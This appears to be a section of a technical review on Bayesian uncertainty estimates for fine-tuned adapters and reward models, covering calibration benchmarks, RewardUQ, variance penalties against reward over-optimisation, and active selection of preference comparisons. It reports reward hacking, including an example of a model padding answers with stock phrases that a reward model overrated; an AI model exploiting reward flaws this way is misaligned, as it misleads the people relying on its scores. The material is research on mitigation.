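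If this explanation is right, the settings for λ matter a great deal. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original implementation, and settings that suited LlaMA2-7B may not suit Qwen3. In that case, the result is stronger evidence that λ should be checked on held-out data before applying Laplace-LoRA than it is evidence about the quality of the approximation itself.

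It would also make reward models a more favourable case. Training made only about two passes over the largest WinoGrande set, where Laplace-LoRA did best. Developers often train reward models for a single pass over tens of thousands of comparisons, and human disagreement keeps many predicted probabilities away from 1. A reward model trained for many passes on a small set of clear-cut comparisons would be at greater risk.

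### Unfamiliar questions and few labels

A Bayesian method should have an advantage over a single fixed temperature on unfamiliar data, because its variance s² can grow there. The evidence from Bayesian Adaptation Gym is mixed. The next table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA and testing on five academic subjects.

| Test subject | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, ordinary | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
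|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 8.2% | 11.9% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Computer science | 13.1% | 9.8% | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Chemistry | 11.6% | 9.8% | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | 13.4% | 13.6% | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Physics | 16.9% | 12.1% | 1.69 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in three subjects, but a higher NLL in all five. In every subject except biology, temperature scaling had the lowest NLL of all nine methods. If Laplace-LoRA's variance had risen only for questions the model was likely to get wrong, the NLL should have improved, so Laplace-LoRA does not seem to have identified those questions well. Both methods were much better than the ordinary adapter.

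In a second test, Samplawski and colleagues trained models on circuits drawn in text characters and tested them on the equivalent logical formulas. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Laplace-LoRA had an NLL of 0.47 on the formulas, worse than the ordinary adapter at 0.43 and temperature scaling at 0.41. In the opposite direction, from formulas to circuits, all three were between 0.62 and 0.64, and BLoB had the lowest NLL at 0.58.

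The evaluation also included radiology images with added noise. Under the heaviest noise, ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA became much less confident. Temperature scaling again did about as well as the Bayesian methods.

The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in active learning, where a model selects the examples to be labelled. The task was to pick the formula that matched a plotted curve. Each round added ten labelled examples and retrained the adapter from scratch. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower NLL than single adapters, and ScalaBL performed best.

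The Bayesian methods chose examples on which their posterior samples disagreed, while the single adapters chose examples with the most uncertain prediction. Each method was also scored on its own predictions, so the advantage could come from choosing better examples, predicting better after the same few examples, or both.

### The cost of a prediction

Temperature scaling adds one division to an ordinary prediction. The sampling methods in Bayesian Adaptation Gym ran the whole network ten times, once for each draw of the weights, and took correspondingly longer. They needed no more peak memory than a single adapter because the draws ran one after another. Only Laplace-LoRA, which uses a backward pass, needed much more peak memory.

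Training took comparatively little compute. A typical run took 5 to 20 minutes on one GPU, though an ensemble of ten needs ten such runs. For a reward model that scores millions of answers during reinforcement learning, prediction compute matters far more than training compute.

### *RewardUQ*: a comparison on reward models

Multiple-choice questions have correct answers, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, therefore gives more direct evidence for reward heads. It compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward:

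- **Bayesian linear head.** A Laplace approximation over one linear layer, on top of a frozen language model.
- **MLP ensemble.** Twenty small neural networks, each with two layers of 128 units, on the same kind of frozen features.
- **LoRA ensemble.** Eight separately trained adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head.
- **Dropout with DPO.** A language model trained directly on preferences by direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose reward is the log ratio of its probability for an answer to that of a reference model. Randomly disabling some of its features 20 times gives a spread of rewards.

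The training datasets are UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the preference mixture for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). Each method trains for a single pass. The final test is RewardBench, which averages results over ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Because none of the training sets is drawn from RewardBench, the test data also differ somewhat in kind from the training data.

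The backbone is either a general-purpose Qwen3 model with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models that their developers had already fine-tuned for reward modelling on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA ensemble and the dropout method needed so much computation that the experiments included them only with backbones of up to 4 billion parameters.

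The two methods with frozen features need similar amounts of computation to score an answer. With 4,096 features, 20 MLP heads take about 11 million multiplications, slightly more than the triangular solve for the Bayesian head. The LoRA ensemble has to run the language model eight times.

### How the ranking score works

*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals around the two rewards do not overlap. Let w be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly (its win rate), c₊ the share of correct predictions that are confident, and c₋ the share of wrong predictions that are confident. The ranking score is

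w c₊/(w + α(1 − w)) − (1 − w) c₋/((1 − w) + αw), with α = 0.2.

At α = 0 the score depends only on c₊ and c₋, so a model with a poor win rate can still do well. At α = 1 it is the share of all pairs that are confidently right minus the share that are confidently wrong. The choice of 0.2 is a compromise. These invented cases show how it behaves:

| Win rate | Correct predictions that are confident | Wrong predictions that are confident | Score |
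|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.62 |

A model that is confident about everything has no useful uncertainty estimate, but at a win rate of 80% it scores higher than a cautious model that is confident in half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones. Raising the win rate by ten points increases the score slightly more than a good uncertainty estimate does. The score is therefore a reasonable summary of a whole reward model, but a poor way to isolate the quality of its posterior.

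### What *RewardUQ* found

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings. It scored lower than the MLP ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback, so *RewardUQ* does not recommend it outright.

The choice of backbone made the most consistent difference. The Bayesian head and the MLP ensemble both performed much better with the Skywork backbones. With the general-purpose Qwen3 models, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method, both of which can adapt the features to the task. The Skywork backbones raised the win rate as well as the share of confident, correct predictions, so part of the gain in the score came from better accuracy.

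Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. The share of confident, correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident errors fell, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Small models tended to predict probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%.

ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, but *RewardUQ* reports a sharp rise in EBCE for the MLP ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The paper's project page nevertheless presents 0.10 and 0.04 as limits that every configuration met.

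### How much this supports the Laplace approximation

The calibration figures give little information about the Bayesian head's posterior. *RewardUQ* computes each predicted probability from the mean rewards and uses the uncertainty only for the bounds. The head's ECE is therefore the ECE of its MAP weights, without MacKay's correction. The EBCE does depend on the posterior, but a model with no uncertainty estimate would also get 0.04 if its ECE were 0.08.

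The remaining metric, the ranking score, depends on the width of the intervals and so on β, the multiplier applied to the standard deviations. β was 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the MLP ensemble and the dropout method. Suppose two rewards differ by 1.5 and each has a standard deviation of 1. The prediction is confident with β = 0.5 because the intervals do not overlap, but not with β = 2, where they do. A different choice of β could therefore change the order of the methods.

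Varying β for each method and plotting c₊ against c₋ would remove this dependence. A method whose curve lies above the others separates right from wrong predictions better at every level of caution. If the curves for the Bayesian head and the MLP ensemble coincided, the difference in their scores would be due to β and the win rate.

For each method, *RewardUQ* discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 on the UltraFeedback validation set, then kept the remaining setting with the highest ranking score. This filter makes the selected models look more alike in calibration than the methods would be in ordinary use. It can still admit intervals that are too narrow, since a model with no uncertainty estimate passes both thresholds if its ECE is below 0.02. The ranking score can then favour narrow intervals among the settings that pass.

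The Bayesian head in this comparison also used the unweighted Hessian. Its success is evidence that a linear head with a rough measure of feature coverage is competitive with larger ensembles. A correctly weighted Laplace approximation could do better or worse on this score.

*RewardUQ* did not test Pólya-Gamma augmentation, VBLL or Laplace-LoRA, so its ranking cannot show which of the four approximations is best. The head-level methods would be easy to add because they can all use the same stored features. The most informative measure would be the NLL of probabilities averaged over each posterior, with temperature-scaled MAP weights as the baseline. A Bayesian head that did not beat this baseline would have no advantage in predicting which answer people prefer, though it might still be useful for ranking pairs by uncertainty.

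Laplace-LoRA needs a separate comparison with the LoRA ensemble, since both account for uncertainty in the features. For each answer, the ensemble of eight needs eight forward passes, while Laplace-LoRA needs one forward and one backward pass. Laplace-LoRA therefore uses roughly a quarter of the computation, but its peak memory is higher. If the two were equally well calibrated, Laplace-LoRA would be the better choice wherever the memory is available.

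## What happens when the uncertainty is used

Another way to test a posterior is to check whether using it improves decisions about which answer to keep and which comparison to show annotators next.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n raises the expected score but also gives more chances of finding an answer the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because it trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

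Yang and colleagues give an extreme example of over-optimisation. Asked to name a company that gives back to the community, a model repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, trust and integrity for hundreds of words. The reward model it was trained against scored this response at 7.1, while a larger model used in place of human judgement scored it at −0.9.

For example, suppose 99% of answers are familiar. Their true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them without error. The other 1% are unfamiliar. Their true quality is −2, and their scores have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 3. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a score of 2.6 and a true quality of 2.2. The highest-scoring of 10,000 has a score of about 5.6 and a true quality of −1.5, because it is usually an unfamiliar answer with a large positive error.

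The usual remedy is to penalise the reward by subtracting k times its standard deviation or variance from its mean. In this example, subtracting one standard deviation from each score raises the true quality of the top-scoring of 10,000 candidates to about 3.0.

If the posterior were correct, a developer who wanted the best average quality would need no penalty. The answer with the highest posterior mean would be the best choice, whatever its variance. The penalty helps here because the scores ignore two facts: unfamiliar answers are usually poor, and their highest scores are mostly error. A successful penalty is therefore evidence that the reward model overrates answers with large variances, which is a fault in its mean. (A developer who particularly wants to avoid bad answers has a separate reason to use one.)

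### The first Laplace-LoRA reward model

In a 2024 experiment, Yang and colleagues applied this remedy to the first reward model with a Laplace-LoRA posterior. The "gold" model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on human preferences, labelled the training comparisons and judged the final answers. The reward model under test was a 70-million-parameter Pythia. A third model, with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

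One set of N = 12,500 answers per prompt is enough to estimate the result for every n up to N. After sorting the answers by reward, the i-th from the bottom has the highest reward in a fraction C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n) of all subsets of size n, where C counts combinations. At n = N there is only one subset per prompt, so the estimate is noisiest at the largest n, which is where over-optimisation appears.

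Without a penalty, the gold reward rose with n, then began to fall at very large n. Both penalties gave considerably higher gold rewards at very large n, and their effect grew with n, as expected if unfamiliar answers won more often as n increased. The variance penalty may have been slightly better at smaller n. Yang and colleagues also tried values of k up to 30 and found that large values worsened results more with the standard-deviation penalty than with the variance penalty.

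A later version of the paper reports that Laplace-LoRA also outperformed ensembles, and that applying it to each member of an ensemble improved results further. In reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it reached the highest gold reward.

These results are encouraging, but the reward model was tiny by current standards, and its errors were measured against another model's judgements rather than people's. The curves for different k also come from the gold model, which a developer would not have, so choosing k in practice would require fresh human judgements of the selected answers. There seems to be no published replication with a larger Laplace-LoRA reward model.

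The experiment also lacks a control that penalizes only the length of an answer's reward gradient. The compressed posterior differs from the prior in only a few directions per adapter matrix, and in all the other directions an answer's variance is proportional to the squared length of its reward gradient. The control would show how much of the benefit depends on the training comparisons.

### Setting the size of the penalty

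Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for k instead of tuning it. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. They imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior over an answer's reward with a worse distribution, but must pay β times the divergence between the two. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

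−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

which equals the mean minus s²/(2β) when the reward r is Gaussian with variance s². The variance penalty therefore has k = 1/(2β), or 5 when β = 0.1. As β grows, the result approaches the mean. As β shrinks, it approaches the worst reward in an ensemble.

The derivation uses the same β for training and for the adversary, though Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two could differ. They also show that treating a high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal gives the mean plus s²/(2β). Bayesian inference alone does not produce the penalty, which comes from the decision to guard against errors.

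These experiments would test the posterior more strictly if k were fixed. If every variance is four times too large, a tuned k can be four times smaller and lead to the same choices, but with a fixed k the error would affect the results. In the three-win example, with β = 1 and an answer whose only feature equals 1, the penalised reward is 1.28 under the exact posterior, 0.96 under the Laplace approximation and 1.61 with the unweighted matrix V.

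### Each answer's variance, or the variance of the difference?

Both penalties that Yang and colleagues tested use the variance of each answer's reward, which can be misleading when two answers share uncertainty. Suppose a head has two independent weights. The comparisons have provided no information about the first, so its mean is 0 and its variance is still 4. The second has mean 3 and variance 0.25. Answer a has features (3, 0) and answer b has features (3.5, 1).

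| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| Mean minus variance | −36.0 | −46.3 |

The difference in rewards has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so b is better with probability 99.6%. But a scores higher after the variance penalty, as it would for any k above 0.23.

A penalty of k standard deviations is safer. The standard deviations of two rewards never differ by more than the standard deviation of their difference, so this penalty can reverse a ranking only when the difference in mean reward is less than k times that standard deviation. But if the two rewards have equal variances, the penalties cancel, even when the data provide no evidence about which answer is better.

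One solution is to measure each answer against a reference for the same prompt, such as the average features φ̄ of all n candidates. The penalty then uses (φ − φ̄)ᵀΣ(φ − φ̄), which removes anything the candidates share. In the example, both answers are equally far from the average, so their penalties are equal and b wins.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a related quantity during reinforcement learning. An answer's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average reward. The smallest change in the head weights that would flip the sign of A has length

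Δ = |A|/‖φ − φ̄‖.

The method multiplies each answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, so answers whose advantage could easily change sign have less influence on training. It sets ε from the values of Δ in each batch. When an answer's Δ is below ε, the multiplier is negative and training pushes the answer in the opposite direction.

If all head weights had equal and independent uncertainty, the ratio Δ would be proportional to the number of posterior standard deviations between A and zero. It therefore uses no information about which comparisons annotators made. Still, in tests on summarisation and instruction-following, the method had the highest win rate in most settings, according to a gold model. It was compared with methods including an ensemble with a variance penalty and the method from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*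 (2024), which derives its uncertainty from the final-layer features of the training data. Evidently, an uncertainty measure can improve reinforcement learning even if it approximates the posterior poorly.

Tests with larger reward models have used other kinds of uncertainty. For instance, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter reward model to output a distribution for each reward and compares it with ensembles. Such studies do not show how a Laplace posterior would perform at that scale.

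### Three meanings of "most uncertain"

When choosing comparisons, it seems natural to ask about the most uncertain pair, but there are several ways to define it. With a Laplace head, s² = δᵀH⁻¹δ is the variance of the reward difference, and labelling the pair multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + p(1 − p)s² if the peak stays where it is. A larger determinant means a smaller posterior volume. A third option is the variance of the win probability, which is roughly p²(1 − p)²s² when s is small. The three criteria can each choose a different pair:

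| Pair | Mean reward difference | s² | p(1 − p)s² | Variance of win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **0.025** | 0.0063 | **0.0015** |
| B | 2 | 0.080 | **0.0084** | 0.0009 |
| C | 3 | **0.100** | 0.0045 | 0.0002 |

Pair C has the largest s², pair B has the largest effect on the determinant, and pair A has the most uncertain win probability. The criteria differ in how strongly they favour close contests.

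Thompson sampling, the method behind VBLL's bandit results, draws one weight vector from the posterior and chooses the answer with the highest reward under it. It therefore selects each answer with the posterior probability that the answer is best, so it sometimes tries uncertain answers but rarely tries clearly bad ones. With a Laplace head, a draw takes one triangular solve and can be used to score every candidate.

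### What produced the gain in Cercola and colleagues' experiment?

Cercola and colleagues combine Thompson sampling with a variance criterion. They use a posterior draw to select the first answer, then choose the second to maximise α times a score that favours strong answers plus 1 − α times the variance of the win probability, with both quantities standardised before weighting.

The language-model experiment used a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and a Laplace posterior over about 512 head weights. Training also updated the last two layers, about 6 million parameters in all, and the posterior ignored uncertainty in most of these. Another reward model, PairRM, replaced the human annotators. The baseline compared two answers drawn at random from the language model. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons.

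| Method | 1,400 comparisons, mean of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.561 | 0.549 |
| α = 0 (variance only) | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.589 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.577 | 0.615 |
| α = 1 (no variance term) | 0.593 | 0.635 |

Every setting beat the baseline, but the variance term does not explain the gain. With 1,400 comparisons, accuracy without the term was less than half a percentage point below the best setting. With 3,500, the setting without it was the most accurate. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model has more data. That is plausible, but the larger experiment had only one run, and the baseline became slightly less accurate with more data, so chance may have influenced the ranking.

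At α = 1, the active method still used the posterior to choose the first answer, through Thompson sampling. But it also chose from a larger set of candidates and favoured answers with high scores, and either of these could improve the training data without any uncertainty estimate. Repeating the experiment with the MAP weights in place of the posterior draw would separate their effects from the effect of the uncertainty.

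Their test on a mathematical function gives the variance term more support. Over 38 runs, searching for the minimum of the Rosenbrock function through comparisons took the fewest queries with α = 0.5. That problem has a single objective and two inputs, so the result may not carry over to language.

### A guarantee for asking about uncertain pairs

Das and colleagues prove a guarantee for choosing the prompt and pair of answers with the largest s². They measure failure by the largest reward lost on any prompt when the learned head chooses the answer. After T comparisons, and ignoring logarithmic factors and the bound on the size of the weights, this loss is at most a constant times

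d√(κ/T),

where d is the number of head weights and κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)). The proof uses the fact that the algorithm always asks about the most uncertain pair. Every other pair must be at least as certain, and repeated questions cannot keep finding large uncertainties in a finite number of directions.

For a head with 4,096 weights and κ = 150, the expression falls to 1 only after about 2.5 billion comparisons. The guarantee supports the selection rule in principle but gives no useful number for a real reward head.

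They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, all but one of N prompts have the same feature difference, and the correct answer to the remaining prompt depends on another direction. If T is much smaller than N, random selection will probably miss that prompt, and the learned head will choose the wrong answer for it. A Bayesian head would make the same mistake, but its variance for that pair would be large enough that the pair would be chosen for labeling. The failure looks severe because it is measured only on the worst prompt. The average loss over 100,000 prompts would be about 0.0001.

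Active selection outperformed random selection in both experiments. The first used film reviews, with GPT-2 as the language model and a sentiment classifier as the annotator. An actively chosen 5% of the 5,000 available comparisons produced a more accurate reward model than a random 40%. After reinforcement learning, the policy from an actively chosen 10% beat the policy from the random 40% in 60% of cases. In the second experiment, which used gemma-2b, dialogue data and another reward model as the annotator, active selection again won 60% to 40%. Das and colleagues had built a training set in which more than half the pairs were close, to make careful selection matter.

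These experiments used the unweighted matrix V, which depends on the pairs that annotators have seen but not on what they chose. With fixed features, the algorithm could therefore select every pair before annotators labeled any of them. The gains are evidence that covering the feature space well helps, and any posterior that led to the same list of pairs would give the same gains.

### Better evidence for the curvature weights

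Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules, including random choice, on features from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A gold reward model labelled the pairs. Their preferred rule chooses a batch that maximises the determinant of

∑ᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)δᵢδᵢᵀ,

where δ comes from the last hidden layer of a small reward network. A second version adds the same sum over earlier comparisons, which with a Gaussian prior gives the Laplace Hessian.

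Both versions ranked answers more accurately than the other rules and varied less between runs. One of the other rules uses the same determinant without the weights p(1 − p). Comparing it with the weighted versions gives the most direct evidence that the weights improve selection, because the features and the form of the rule stay the same. A rule that always chose the pairs with p nearest 50% also did worse, so choosing close contests is not enough on its own.

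The success of the first version does not fit a Bayesian explanation well, because this version ignores all earlier comparisons and its matrix is therefore not the precision of the current posterior. Much of the benefit may come from making each batch varied and informative, and tracking what the reward model has already learned may matter little. Shen and colleagues also found that smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better.

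### The same uncertainty with different rules

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules using the same type of uncertainty estimate throughout, an ensemble of small heads rather than a Laplace approximation. For each prompt, 30 language models supplied candidate answers, and another language model judged the pair that the rule selected. The researchers then trained models with 8 billion parameters on each resulting dataset. The table gives improvements over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

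| Selection rule | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | Fine-tuned language model, mean of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Thompson sampling for both answers | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Best answer in one draw, worst in another | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest plausible gap | 0.339 | 0.120 |

They treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and below 0.008 on the other tests as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random for training a reward model, and it was worse for fine-tuning. Thompson sampling was worse than random choice for both. It found good answers, as intended, but comparing two good answers gave little training signal. The last two rules worked much better because they paired a strong answer with a weak one.

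This seems to conflict with the weight p(1 − p), which is largest for close contests, but that weight measures information about a linear head on fixed features. Melikidze and colleagues trained whole language models, and clear contrasts may be more useful for learning the features.

In a smaller study, Kristiadi and colleagues used a Laplace approximation and chose comparisons by BALD, which maximises the expected information about the weights. BALD performed worse than random selection on all their test functions. They measured how well the learned preferences guided a search for the best input, and information about all the weights may have been a poor proxy for success in that search.

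### Separating the posterior from the rule

These studies usually change several things at once, so a better decision does not show that the posterior is better. An active method may have more candidates to choose from, and a penalised method has a tuned k. Studies also use different backbones, which *RewardUQ* found to have a large effect on performance.

A cleaner experiment would keep the features, candidates and decision rule fixed and change only the covariance. It could compare the Laplace covariance H⁻¹ with V⁻¹ and with draws from the Pólya-Gamma sampler. Tuning k separately for each would show whether they rank the answers' uncertainty correctly, and fixing k would show whether their overall width is right. The experiment should also include the identity matrix. If it selected equally good answers, the penalty's benefit would not depend on the human comparisons.
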